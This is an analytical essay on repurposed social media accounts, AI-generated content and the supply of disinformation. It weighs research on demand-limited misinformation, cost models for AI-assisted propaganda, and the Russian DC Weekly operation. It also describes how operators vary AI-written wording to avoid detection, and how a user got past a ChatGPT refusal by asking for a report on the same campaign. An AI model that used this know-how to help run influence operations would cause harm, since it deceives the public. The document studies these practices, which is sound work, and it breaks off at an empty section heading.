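# AI-made content, repurposed social media accounts and the supply of disinformation

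## What repurposed accounts are and where AI-made content comes in

A repurposed account is a social media account that has switched to an unrelated name and subject but kept its followers. Many such accounts pass through an account market, meaning the websites, forums and chat groups where people buy and sell accounts with followers. Repurposing is older than generative AI, but AI has made it much cheaper to fill an account with videos and pictures that attract an audience. This raises the question of whether AI also changes how much disinformation reaches people.

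One repurposed YouTube channel originally posted entertaining facts, mostly in videos made with AI tools. It had 1.19 million subscribers when its owner listed it on Fameswap, an online marketplace for social media accounts. It later carried political news, including stories about Russia, Ukraine and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and no trace of the facts channel remained. *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) shows the two versions side by side, with the old page reconstructed from metadata. The case is good evidence that an audience of that size can move from trivia to politics. It is unknown whether anyone then deceived that audience, because the researchers did not check whether the political videos were true.

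### How an account changes identity and keeps its followers

YouTube gives every channel a permanent 24-character ID that starts with "UC". The holder can change the handle (the short name that begins with @), the title and the description, which are what a viewer would normally recognise. The handle only points to the ID, and subscribers stay with the channel, so a person who subscribed to a facts channel remains subscribed to whatever it becomes. According to YouTube's help page, a holder may change the name and the handle twice in any 14 days. A verified channel loses its badge when its name changes.

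YouTube forbids the sale and transfer of handles, but this does little to prevent repurposing because the buyer of a channel will replace the old handle anyway.

In *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2020) reported that Facebook kept a log of old names and notified the followers of popular pages when a name changed, and that Reddit did not allow name changes. YouTube and Twitter had no such countermeasures. An account's new holder can also delete its old posts by hand. Among the accounts that Elmas and colleagues labelled, at least one old tweet was deleted along with the name change in 32% of repurposings, compared with 5% of other screen name changes.

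Part of the reason followers do not notice the change may be the recommendation feed, in which the platform's software picks the posts, including posts from accounts the user does not follow. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, one of the researchers behind the YouTube study, told Tubefilter (2025), a trade publication on online video, that people have lost some control over what they watch. He said viewers used to search for a channel by name, or were at least more aware of which one they were watching, and that short videos have weakened that habit. This explanation is plausible, but the interview does not test it.

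Elmas and colleagues count an account as repurposed only if a substantial change gives it a brand new identity or purpose and misleads the public about its history. This excludes the American president's account, @POTUS, because the public knows that it passes from one president to the next. It also excludes the prank in which hackers renamed Burger King's account after McDonald's, since the profile text gave the joke away. Cuevas and colleagues used a similar test for YouTube. The new handle and title must have no perceivable connection with the old ones, which rules out a change from @HealthReporter to @TheHealthReporter. The new description must also not mention the former name, reuse text from the old one or link to the same resources.

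Neither definition requires the new content to be false or harmful. A page of cat videos that becomes a fitness page and hides its past is also a repurposed account, so a large count of such accounts can include some that post nothing false or harmful.

### Sold, hacked or changed by the owner

The Turkish account "Oy ve Hilesi" ("Vote and Fraud") is a clear example of an account that was sold and repurposed. According to Elmas and colleagues, it began by posing as an attractive young woman and tweeting romantic quotes to collect followers. The owner sold it on an underground forum when it had 40,000 followers. The buyer deleted the old tweets, replaced the name, picture and description, and used the account during the 2015 Turkish elections to attack "Oy ve Ötesi" ("Vote and Beyond"), an organisation that favoured the opposition. In September 2022 the account still had 34,000 of its followers.

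Accounts on platforms other than Twitter and YouTube are also sold, including outside dedicated marketplaces. Mantzarlis (2026), in *How much does a TikTok account cost?*, counted more than 2,000 TikTok accounts for sale in a single WhatsApp group over five months, at prices from 95 cents to $235. TikTok's terms of service forbid the trade.

Hackers steal accounts instead of buying them. In one case, hackers took over the YouTube channel of Aisack, a Chilean musician, made it look like an official Tesla channel and used it to run a bitcoin scheme.

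In other cases, the same operators keep the account and change its identity. Elmas and colleagues describe a troll account, first seen as "Pen_Air", that became "Blacks4DTrump" and grew from 1,200 followers to 9,000 under that name. After 11 months, its operators deleted every tweet and renamed it "southlonestar2", posing as an American with far-right, anti-Islamist views. Researchers found it while studying the trolls of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 American election. This was an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert effort to shape public opinion, often for a state or a political client.

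Outsiders often cannot tell which of these has happened. Silverman (2025), in *How repurposed YouTube channels spread misinformation and undermine platform integrity*, found a channel, Pak Gov Update, that went from short videos about Pakistani government benefits to half-hour, AI-narrated videos about the trial of the musician Sean "Diddy" Combs. Another channel had shown embroidery to Brazilians before it switched to covering the same trial in English. Silverman could not tell whether the owners had sold these channels or had changed the subject themselves to make money. The remedy depends on what happened. Even a well-enforced ban on sales would not stop an owner from changing subject, and a hacked channel is mainly a problem of account security.

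### Cases from before generative AI

Elmas and colleagues studied an archive of tweets from September 2011 to June 2020, before chatbots and image generators were widely used. Their classifier flagged more than 100,000 accounts that may have been repurposed. The figure is rough, and they advise having an expert verify flagged accounts, but it leaves little doubt that people repurposed accounts on a large scale without AI-made content.

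A case from Paraguay also had no reported link to AI. In 2022, more than 22,000 people found that they were following @HonorColoradoOk, an account affiliated with the ruling party, without having chosen to. They had followed @InfoVacunatePy, a government-linked account with updates on vaccination sites. Cuevas and colleagues write that somebody "allegedly" sold it, so the sale is not certain. With the presidential election a year away, users complained, the press covered it, and the owners removed the account within days. In this case the followers noticed the change, perhaps because the switch from vaccination sites to party politics was so abrupt and the country so polarised.

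In a better-documented Spanish case, the disinformation came first. In 2020 Miguel and Grégoire, of the research organisation EU DisinfoLab, investigated La Verdadera Izquierda ("The True Left"), an anonymous blog that set out to "unmask" the Spanish left. A network of Twitter accounts and Facebook pages spread the blog's false and polarising articles, some copied from material Spanish fact-checkers had already debunked. The same accounts posted large numbers of links to Amazon products. Every link carried one of six tracking IDs, which the researchers traced to the blog's main contributor, "Sergarlo", or to people close to him. Amazon paid a commission whenever a reader bought something through a link.

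Some of the accounts then changed their names. In a follow-up, Miguel and Grégoire reported that the newspaper El Diario had confirmed that the operator was selling them. José Casado, a local politician of the far-right party Vox, paid €200 for @YoEstoyConVox ("I am with Vox"), which had 3,000 followers. *La Verdadera Izquierda*, an EU DisinfoLab newsletter item from June 2020, quotes his explanation: "I bought it because my account was blocked and it was for sale."

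A small renewable energy company bought a nationalist Twitter account, @Patria_Espana, and the Facebook page Orgullo Patrio ("Patriotic Pride"). It learned only afterwards what they had been used for. The seller had automated the Amazon links, and the Twitter account kept posting them for a while after the sale. Meanwhile, someone opened a new Patria_Espana account, told readers that Twitter had censored the old one, and began rebuilding the audience.

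Casado bought an audience that already liked his party, while the energy company bought followers of nationalist agitation, who were presumably not much use to it. An audience keeps the interests that brought it together, at least for a time, so a large account may not suit every later purpose. This also means that disinformation can be used to attract followers, as well as being what the account later spreads to them.

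### Two different jobs for AI

AI can enter this process at two points, and discussions of "AI and disinformation" often run them together.

AI can make the harmless content that first attracts followers. This is audience building, which means posting mainly to gain followers whom the owner can later sell, advertise to or show something else. The channel of entertaining facts used AI in this way. Such videos can be entirely true, so a fact-checker who looked at the channel before the change might have found nothing wrong. People could have written everything the channel posted afterwards.

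AI can also make the content that the audience sees later, including any disinformation. The Combs videos that Silverman found are an example, since the AI narration came after the switch. AI can be used this way without repurposing an account. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) described a business in which human actors read scripts while posing as independent commentators, and AI helped to produce cheap, sensationalised political videos to earn advertising money. YouTube terminated 20 channels. Sensationalised videos are not necessarily false, but the same method could produce disinformation.

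Using AI to make the bait lowers the cost of reaching people, but not the cost of producing the deceptive message. If AI makes the message instead, production costs less, but the operator still has to find an audience. An operator can also do both.

The uses can be hard to tell apart, even in good data. Cuevas and colleagues found AI-made content more often on repurposed channels than on ordinary ones. At different points in their paper, they explain this by saying that AI helps people harvest audiences and that automated production is a cheap way to fill a newly acquired channel. The association alone does not show which use is more common.

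### Supply, demand and four views

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads in order to deceive. The same video can be disinformation when a political operative posts it and misinformation when a follower shares it in good faith. Intentions are hard to observe, and checking the accuracy of thousands of videos is even harder, so researchers often measure policy-sensitive content instead. This is content, much of it true, on subjects that platform rules regulate, such as politics, health, finance and gambling.

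The supply of disinformation is how much of it people produce and distribute at a given cost. The prices of social media accounts show part of the distribution cost. Casado paid about seven euro cents per follower. Miguel and Grégoire found a Facebook page with some 60,000 followers at a starting price of $580, or about one cent per follower. The buyer gets a list of followers, who may never see a given post or may ignore it.

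Demand for misinformation is people's readiness to seek out, watch, believe or share misleading content. The concept is harder to apply to a repurposed account than to, say, a conspiracy website, because the account's followers originally followed it for different content.

Researchers and journalists have explained the effect of cheap AI content and repurposed accounts in four main ways. One view is that additional supply changes little because demand is limited and people who want misleading content can already find plenty. Another is that cheaper production matters in itself because it lets people make more disinformation, in more versions and languages, than they could afford to make by hand. Cuevas and colleagues suggest a less direct effect, in which harmless AI-made content attracts audiences who can later be shown disinformation, even if that disinformation is made without AI. The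 fourth view is that disinformation is largely a by-product of the pursuit of creator payments, which platforms make to account holders according to the views or engagement their posts get.

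## The view that demand, not supply, limits misinformation

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that extra misinformation can spread further only if people want some that they cannot find, or if misinformation is scarce, and that neither is true. They therefore expect generative AI to have modest effects at best, however much it lowers the cost of production.

A shortage of false stories is fairly easy to rule out as the limit on misinformation. They were cheap to make before AI, they are rarely behind a paywall, and many already go unnoticed.

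On this view, few people can be looking for a falsehood that nobody has supplied, because people have always been good at making up stories and can now publish them to the whole world. Demand is also easy to satisfy, because the audience cares more about the broad narrative than the particular content. Someone who believes that elections are rigged can draw on many stories to that effect, and a new AI-made one would mostly replace an older one.

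Two patterns support this view. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. Heavy consumers of misinformation have no special access to it, but their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship makes them more likely to seek it out.

The last step in the argument is that misinformation has no effect until somebody sees it, and people can look at only so much. This step is weaker than it seems, because misleading AI-made posts can displace other posts, which raises exposure even if nobody spends more time online. The argument therefore depends mostly on its claim about demand, and much of the evidence for that claim comes from studies of what people consume.

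### What people consume

Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, measured Americans' media use from January 2016 to December 2018. They combined three panels from the audience-measurement companies Nielsen and Comscore: a Nielsen television panel of about 100,000 people, a Nielsen panel that recorded which web pages people opened on desktop computers, and a Comscore panel covering desktop and mobile use. They defined fake news consumption as time spent on 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as sources of fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan news.

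Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on media of all kinds, some 400 of them on content unrelated to news. Fake news took up 0.15% of the total, or roughly 40 seconds a day, and about 1% of the time people spent on news. Just under 2% of the desktop panel consumed more fake news than mainstream news online, and most of these people read very little online news of any kind.

An average can hide a small group of people who see very different news. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) looked for such a group by linking voter registration records to 16,442 Twitter accounts that were active between August and early December 2016. They sampled tweets from the accounts each person followed and kept the political tweets that linked to an outside web page. The 300 fake news sources they listed supplied 5% of these potential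 exposures.

One per cent of the panel had 80% of the exposures to fake news sources, and 0.1%, or about 16 accounts, did nearly 80% of the sharing. The researchers thought many of these accounts were probably partly automated. Excluding the heaviest users, the average person had 204 potential exposures in the last month of the campaign, or around ten actual exposures if people see about 5% of the tweets in their feeds.

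The demand view predicts such concentration, since people on Twitter chose whom to follow. But the heaviest consumers took in politics of every kind. The median one had almost 4,700 potential exposures to political links a day, compared with 49 for the median panel member, so some of their exposure to fake news reflects a strong interest in politics in general. That interest does not explain all of it, because Grinberg and colleagues found that fake news was unusually concentrated even for political content on Twitter.

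Low consumption may also have causes other than low demand. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, attribute the low prevalence of misinformation to existing efforts to fight it. If they are right, the consumption studies measure how much misinformation people consume while platforms, fact-checkers and others limit its spread. People might consume more if misinformation became easier to put in front of them.

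### The estimate of 20 to 100 times

Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that for AI to tip the scales in favour of misinformation, it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content. They cite a paper by Acerbi and colleagues, which does not state this ratio, but the ratio follows from the paper's estimate that misinformation makes up about 1% to 5% of people's news.

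Suppose that a share *m* of the news people see is misinformation, and that AI leads them to accept *a* percentage points more of the misinformation and *b* points more of the reliable news. They then accept *m* × *a* more misinformation and (1 − *m*) × *b* more reliable news. These amounts are equal when *a*/*b* = (1 − *m*)/*m*. For them to be equal, *a* must be 19 times *b* if misinformation is 5% of the news, and 99 times *b* if it is 1%.

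Acerbi and colleagues built a simulation on the same reasoning. Its 1,000 simulated people saw news that was 5% misinformation and 95% reliable, and they accepted 30% of the misinformation and 60% of the reliable news. The score was the amount of reliable news they accepted minus the amount of misinformation they accepted, which averages 57 − 1.5 = 55.5 per 100 items. Persuading everyone to reject all misinformation would raise the score by only 1.5. The researchers report that raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point does as much good. Based on the averages, the increase needed is about 1.6 percentage points, but this hardly affects the argument.

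In another version, accepting misinformation caused more of it to appear, as might happen through sharing or recommendations. Misinformation became common only when this feedback was about 100 times stronger than it was for reliable news, which the researchers considered highly unrealistic.

This argument is sound about the overall balance of people's news, but it is a poor guide to how much disinformation reaches them. If misinformation grew from 1% of the news to 3%, reliable news would still dominate, but people would see three times as much misinformation. The score also weights all items equally. Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that a few falsehoods might do extraordinary damage. They reply that even alarming misinformation mostly seems to have had minimal effects, and that a true report can counter each falsehood, but a true report can do that only if it reaches the people who saw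 the falsehood.

### The cost of reaching people

Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that AI lowers the cost of making misinformation but not the cost of getting it to people, which they see as the bottleneck. This claim bears directly on repurposed accounts. Simon and Altay add in *Generative AI and elections* that platforms charge for targeting and that some audiences cost more to reach than others.

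A repurposed account is a way to buy reach, as the Vox politician did when he could no longer use his own account. If AI-made bait makes such accounts cheaper to grow, AI lowers the cost of distribution too. That would leave room for the view that people use AI to build audiences they can exploit later.

In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier imagined chatbots that form relationships with large numbers of people and only then begin to feed them misinformation. They called the possibility entirely speculative and did not discuss it further. Repurposing follows the same sequence, since a page first attracts followers with facts or cat videos and later spreads misinformation, and people were already doing it when the footnote was written.

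The premise about unmet demand also applies differently to repurposed accounts, because whoever grows the account only has to meet a demand for entertainment. IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from a policy institute at Columbia University, suggests that "AI slop", meaning cheap, mass-produced AI content, may reflect a mismatch between cultural demand and what human creators supply. If so, AI content could attract large new audiences even in a country where everyone who wants misinformation already has plenty.

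Those audiences would not necessarily accept what comes next. The claims about reach and demand are separate and in some tension. If everyone who wants misinformation already has it, easier reach only brings it to people who were not looking for it and may scroll past. But if limited reach is holding misinformation back, some people must be willing to watch or believe it once it arrives, so demand is not fully met. Both claims can be true only if most of the people still to be reached are uninterested. Whether they are depends on what the followers of a facts channel do when it starts posting politics, which the consumption studies do not cover.

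### AI in the 2024 elections

The elections of 2024 gave sceptics a chance to check their prediction. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that other influences had overshadowed AI, among them politicians' own willingness to lie. They collected counts from several countries and organisations:

| Where | What was in the count | AI-generated items |
|---|---|---|
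| India | 1,858 viral messages in a set of 2 million WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen, about 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes, general election | 16 confirmed cases |
| European Union and France | The same, EU and French elections combined | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project recorded | About 6% |
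| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified during the elections | Less than 1% |

The most worrying case came from Slovakia. Two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio clip suggested that the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud. It went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think the clip's effect is unclear. They think distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling probably explain both why so many people shared the clip and the election result.

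The counts are consistent enough to establish that AI-made fakes were a small part of the misinformation people noticed in 2024. But they would exclude most of what a repurposed account does, because neither harmless AI-made bait nor falsehoods written by people count as AI-made misinformation.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI in the WIRED AI Elections Project, the magazine's collection of known cases from elections around the world. They judged whether each one was meant to deceive and, if so, estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

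Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases, or 39 of 74 without the four financial scams. Many of these were campaign materials, such as a translated speech. In Venezuela, journalists used AI avatars to report on the government without exposing themselves to retribution. Each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They give examples of such "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or staging. In India, somebody used jump cuts to remove the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project recorded seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-made items in the American election.

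They conclude from this that AI changes little. Successful misinformation, they argue, goes to people who already agree with it and don't demand high production values, and additional supply competes for the same attention. They also doubt that better tools will change this, since people's reasons for wanting misinformation have nothing to do with the quality of the tools.

Their cost estimate of a few hundred dollars is persuasive for a single fake, but AI can make one for far less. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who cloned President Biden's voice for a robocall in New Hampshire said it took him 20 minutes and cost one dollar. The saving hardly matters to a political consultant who wants one recording, but it could matter to someone who wants a thousand. The argument that cheaper production matters is based on such large numbers of fakes.

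Fear of legal and reputational harm may also explain the finding that half the uses were not deceptive. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit these risks. The anonymous owner of a repurposed account has much less to lose than a campaign or a known influencer, so the restraint of 2024 may not extend to these accounts. The paper also treats social context as a key bottleneck on whether content finds an audience, and contrasts this with the emphasis that Simon, Kapoor and their co-authors place on quality, cost and distribution.

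### What Simon and Altay conceded in 2025

In their 2023 article, Simon, Altay and Mercier said they knew of no argument for a massive imbalance between AI's benefits to misinformation and to reliable information. Two years later, Simon and Altay kept the article's main conclusion but accepted that there is probably some imbalance. News organisations have reputations to protect and use AI cautiously, while people who make misinformation have little to lose from exposure. Newsrooms also tend to have more money, so a further fall in costs helps them less. Simon and Altay therefore assume that cheap, high-quality production benefits misinformation producers proportionally more.

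They still expect little harm, partly because people care more about the source of a claim than its polish. A shaky phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a flawless one shared by an ordinary user, and AI can do little to make a source more trustworthy. This is a good reason to expect little harm from fakes posted by unknown accounts. It is less reassuring when a repurposed account already has a million subscribers, though it is an open question how much people trust a channel whose name they may not remember.

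The authors also allow that AI-made content could have a stronger effect in "data voids", where few other messages circulate. They agree that flooding people with content is concerning when those people are unsure whom to trust and lack control over what they see, but reply that in practice people still turn to mainstream media, even where trust in it is low. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections, but not subtler ones, and they call for much better data.

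### Rich countries, old feeds and lists of websites

Most of this evidence comes from wealthy democracies. Simon, Altay and Mercier could not rule out larger harms elsewhere, although they thought the benefits might be larger there too. Acerbi and colleagues warned that misinformation may be more common in the global south than in the countries they had figures for. Simon and Altay later cautioned against assuming that people in poorer countries are more gullible, but accepted that institutions such as a free press are often weaker there. Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument may apply best to close, polarised races in which the main parties are equally able to reach voters, because such voters already have all the misinformation they want. A one-sided contest, or a subject nobody has campaigned on yet, could leave more room for new supply.

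The way the two American studies counted fake news is a more serious problem for the question of repurposed accounts. Both defined it by its publisher. Grinberg and colleagues counted only tweets that linked outside Twitter, so a false claim in the text of a tweet did not count. Allen and colleagues estimated what people saw in their Facebook, Twitter and Reddit feeds from the links they clicked. For YouTube they used the site's own "news and politics" category, which does not separate true videos from false ones. They acknowledge that they would misclassify social media content with no link to a listed website, as well as falsehoods from generally reliable outlets. A repurposed YouTube channel would not appear on their list of 98 sites.

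The researchers also overcounted in one respect, because they treated every minute on a hyperpartisan site such as Breitbart as fake news, including minutes spent on accurate stories. Even if the true amount were ten times the estimate, it would be only 1.5% of Americans' media time. The studies are therefore decent evidence that misinformation was a minor part of the average American's media consumption in those years, but weak evidence about how much of it came from accounts that posed as something else.

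Grinberg and colleagues inferred exposure from the accounts each person followed, which made sense for Twitter in 2016 but would miss much of what people see in a recommendation feed. AIhub's *What is AI slop?* (2025) mentions research in which social media users who followed no AI-slop pages were still recommended engagement bait, such as pictures of babies wrapped in cabbage. The demand view relies on a link between what people seek and what they see, and such recommendations weaken that link. Simon and Altay maintain that the people most susceptible to misinformation actively search for it. Even if they do, most exposure may not come from searching, and measuring how much does would require evidence from current feeds.

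Demand may also respond to supply. Open Forum's *How AI rots our information* describes an economic model by Joseph Stiglitz in which disinformation helps to polarise the public. Polarised people look for content that confirms their views, which rewards the producers of disinformation and drives quality news out of business. A model of this kind cannot show how large the effect is, but it does show that a study of demand at one moment could miss one that builds up over years.

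The election record is now two years old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the absence of catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel was a different kind of test. Hundreds of AI-generated videos flooded X during the war, according to Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*. A few days after the first strikes on Iran, one video appeared to show missiles destroying buildings in Tel Aviv. Tens of thousands of people watched it, and hundreds of accounts shared it, including that of Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel.

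This looks like a case of the unmet demand that Simon, Altay and Mercier thought unlikely. Many people wanted to see Iran's response, real footage may have been scarce, and people could use AI to make fake footage within days. But tens of thousands of viewers is a modest audience on X, and hundreds of fake videos could still be a small fraction of what people saw of the war.

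## The view that cheaper production makes disinformation more plentiful and more varied

An influence operation may need thousands or even millions of posts, and many operations have paid people to write them. Those who think cheaper production matters expect AI to reduce this cost, so that the same budget pays for more disinformation. They also expect AI to let operators write in languages and on subjects they could not manage before.

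### A cost model from 2023

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, calculated how reliable a language model had to be to save a propagandist money. The reasoning still applies, although the prices used in the calculation are out of date.

Suppose a writer earns a wage of *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts in that time, so that each post costs *w*/*L*. Now let a language model write the drafts while the same person prompts it and reviews the results. If this is *a* times as fast as writing, the person gets through *aL* drafts an hour, and the labour cost of each draft is *w*/(*aL*). Running the model adds an inference cost, *IC*. Only a share *p* of the drafts are usable, perhaps after a light edit, so the team needs 1/*p* drafts for every post it publishes. The team is cheaper than the writer when:

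(*w*/(*aL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

Musser used press reports on Russian operations to estimate that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. The cost per post averaged $0.44 and ranged from $0.06 to $1.91.

With that average of $0.44, a review speed-up of 5 and an inference cost of one cent, a draft costs $0.44/5 + $0.01, or just under ten cents. If half the drafts are usable, a published post costs about $0.20, less than half the price of one written by hand. If only a quarter are usable, it costs about $0.39. The team breaks even when *p*, the share of usable drafts, is about 0.22.

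Musser drew the inputs at random from their ranges 10,000 times and got an average break-even point of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.51. Most of that uncertainty comes from the review speed-up, which Musser set between 2 and 10 based on studies of programmers using AI coding tools. Reviewing propaganda may be faster or slower than reviewing code.

The savings could be large for a big operation. Musser estimated that if three in four AI drafts were usable, AI would save about $3 million over ten million tweets, although the interval ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Using data that Twitter released, he also estimated that accounts linked to each of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had posted at least 15 million tweets by the end of 2021.

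AI companies can push the cost back up by detecting misuse and closing accounts, but only to a point, because an operator can download an open model and run it where no company is watching. Musser estimated that if 70% of the open model's text were usable, compared with 75% for the company's model, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of ten million posts before the operator would switch.

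A model's refusal may achieve little, as a case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to the user's reports, the operation also ran Chinese models itself.

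### What cheaper and better models change

Running a language model was a small part of the cost of producing disinformation in 2023 and now costs almost nothing. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, compared prices for producing ten news articles a day. A Chinese content service would charge about $4,500 a month. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model from late 2023, could write them for 30 cents a month, or a tenth of a cent per article, and a short post would cost even less.

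But cheaper inference hardly changes the result of Musser's calculation. With the same wage and review speed as before, the costs per published post are:

| Usable share of drafts (*p*) | Inference at one cent a draft | Inference at almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $0.39 | $0.35 |
| 0.5 | $0.20 | $0.18 |
| 0.9 | $0.11 | $0.10 |

More reliable models bring a much bigger gain. Williams and colleagues gave 13 models, released between 2019 and 2024, about 2,200 requests for material that could serve a disinformation campaign in a British election. Only three models explicitly refused more than 10% of the requests in any category. The researchers then asked 2,340 people in Britain to tell the models' text from human writing, and nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time on average. *p* is probably far above 0.25 for short posts, though neither result measures it directly,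 since an operator might reject a draft that reads like human writing but makes the wrong point. Models have also improved since the study.

Once most drafts are usable, nearly all of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time, so the operator can save much more only by reviewing faster or not at all. Without review, a post costs a fraction of a cent. Musser thought that skipping review could already work in 2023 for campaigns meant to distract people, where the quality of each post hardly matters.

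Musser's model covers only the making of content, not the accounts that post it or the work of getting it seen. Musser notes that a large network of accounts often costs more to maintain than the content does to write. If content were a quarter of an operation's budget, halving its cost would save only an eighth of the total. Some distribution is also cheap but unreliable. When NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, bought fake comments on advertisements as a test, Instagram posts received more than three times the expected number. Sellers delivered about a quarter of the expected comments on X and none on TikTok.

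### DC Weekly before and after AI

The most detailed evidence from a real operation concerns DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and had invented journalists. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) had already collected a nearly complete record of its posts. Their *Generative propaganda*, which has the same title as the interview study of influencers and political consultants, analyses the 22,889 articles that the site published from April to November 2023, or about 94 a day.

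At first, the operators copied articles word for word, changing little except the name of the source. They took most of them from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. They stopped copying on 20 September. New articles still used the facts, quotations and pictures from a story another outlet had published that day, but a web search no longer found the same sentences elsewhere. One article from the first day of the change included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

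After the site adopted AI, its daily output was 2.4 times the earlier level. Output had slowed in the two months before adoption, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline. This gives a lower estimate than a simple before-and-after comparison would.

Musser's model does not explain this increase very well. It compares AI with people who write their own posts, but DC Weekly's operators had been copying and pasting, which costs almost nothing. AI may have saved them time choosing what to publish. The software left notes in some articles showing that it scored possible source stories for importance.

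AI also gave the operators more stories to choose from. A propagandist who copies articles needs sources that already have the right slant. With AI, the operators could take a story from a mainstream outlet and add the slant, or have a Russian state media article translated into English. Other stray notes show that they asked for a cynical tone about NATO and the American government, and for articles that favoured Republicans.

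To measure how varied the articles were, Wack and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words into topics (here 28) and estimates how much of an article belongs to each. They calculated each article's entropy, −Σ *q* log *q*, where *q* is a topic's share of the article and the sum runs over all 28 topics. Entropy is zero if an article has only one topic and rises as the article spreads over more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. If the logarithms are natural, this is roughly like going from 1.3 equally weighted topics per article to 1.6.

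The measure describes the mix of topics within each article, so it is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that the site covered a wider range of topics. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would cover every topic but have an average entropy of zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence of variety. The researchers also found more coverage of guns, crime and international news in October than in June. The Hamas attack of 7 October explains part of the change, but coverage of guns and crime still rose after the researchers controlled for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

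They then tested whether the AI-assisted articles were less persuasive. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and summarized the main claim of each. Then 880 American adults read articles from one period or the other and rated their agreement with the claims and the credibility of the website. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement above its baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the site about equally credible in both cases.

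The survey is decent evidence that using AI did not make the articles unpersuasive, at least on Ukraine. It cannot establish that the two kinds of article were equally persuasive, and twenty articles are a small sample. Survey participants were also given the articles to read, whereas readers of a website have to find them first.

The study has bigger limits as a test of how AI affects the supply of disinformation. It covers one website, and the researchers could not rule out that the operators changed something else in September, such as their staff or budget. The researchers measured what the site published but not how many people read it.

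Most of the articles also served to make DC Weekly look like a working news site, which gave credibility to more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. A 2.4-fold increase in articles therefore does not mean that the number of invented stories grew by as much. Much of the AI-assisted content served a similar purpose to the harmless videos on an account that someone plans to repurpose, although it was more slanted.

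### Posts that do not look copied

AI gave DC Weekly's operators a wider choice of material, and it can give operators on social media varied wording. The traditional way to make a few people look like many is to post the same message from many accounts, which researchers call "copypasta". This costs nothing, but the repeated text helps platforms and attentive users detect the network.

For the study *Generative Propaganda*, Madeleine Daepp of Microsoft Research and her colleagues interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, officials, researchers and others who track manipulation, and in India they also spoke to influencers, consultants and advertisers who make political content. An Indian influencer said that ChatGPT supplied a greater variety of captions than a hired writer would, which mattered because fact-checkers and journalists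 notice repetitive posts and call them out as sponsored. Operators in India still paid people to post, since labour there is cheap, and wanted AI to vary the content.

It is less clear whether varied wording also persuades people better. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, took copied messages from two real campaigns, one about the 2020 American election and one about Covid-19, and had a ChatGPT model paraphrase them. The vocabulary became 44% more varied, while the meaning stayed much the same. The paper also reports an experiment with 1,200 people. Compared with a control group, those who saw the paraphrased posts thought more people agreed with the campaign's broad false claim. Copied posts had no significant effect on this belief.

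But the difference between paraphrased and copied posts was not significant for perceived agreement or most other outcomes. Daepp and colleagues cite this research as showing that people are significantly more likely to see a real consensus in paraphrased posts than in copied ones, which overstates the published result. Dash and colleagues also found that leading detectors of AI-written text failed to recognise the paraphrases. Varied wording may therefore help a network mainly by delaying its discovery.

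### New languages and local subjects

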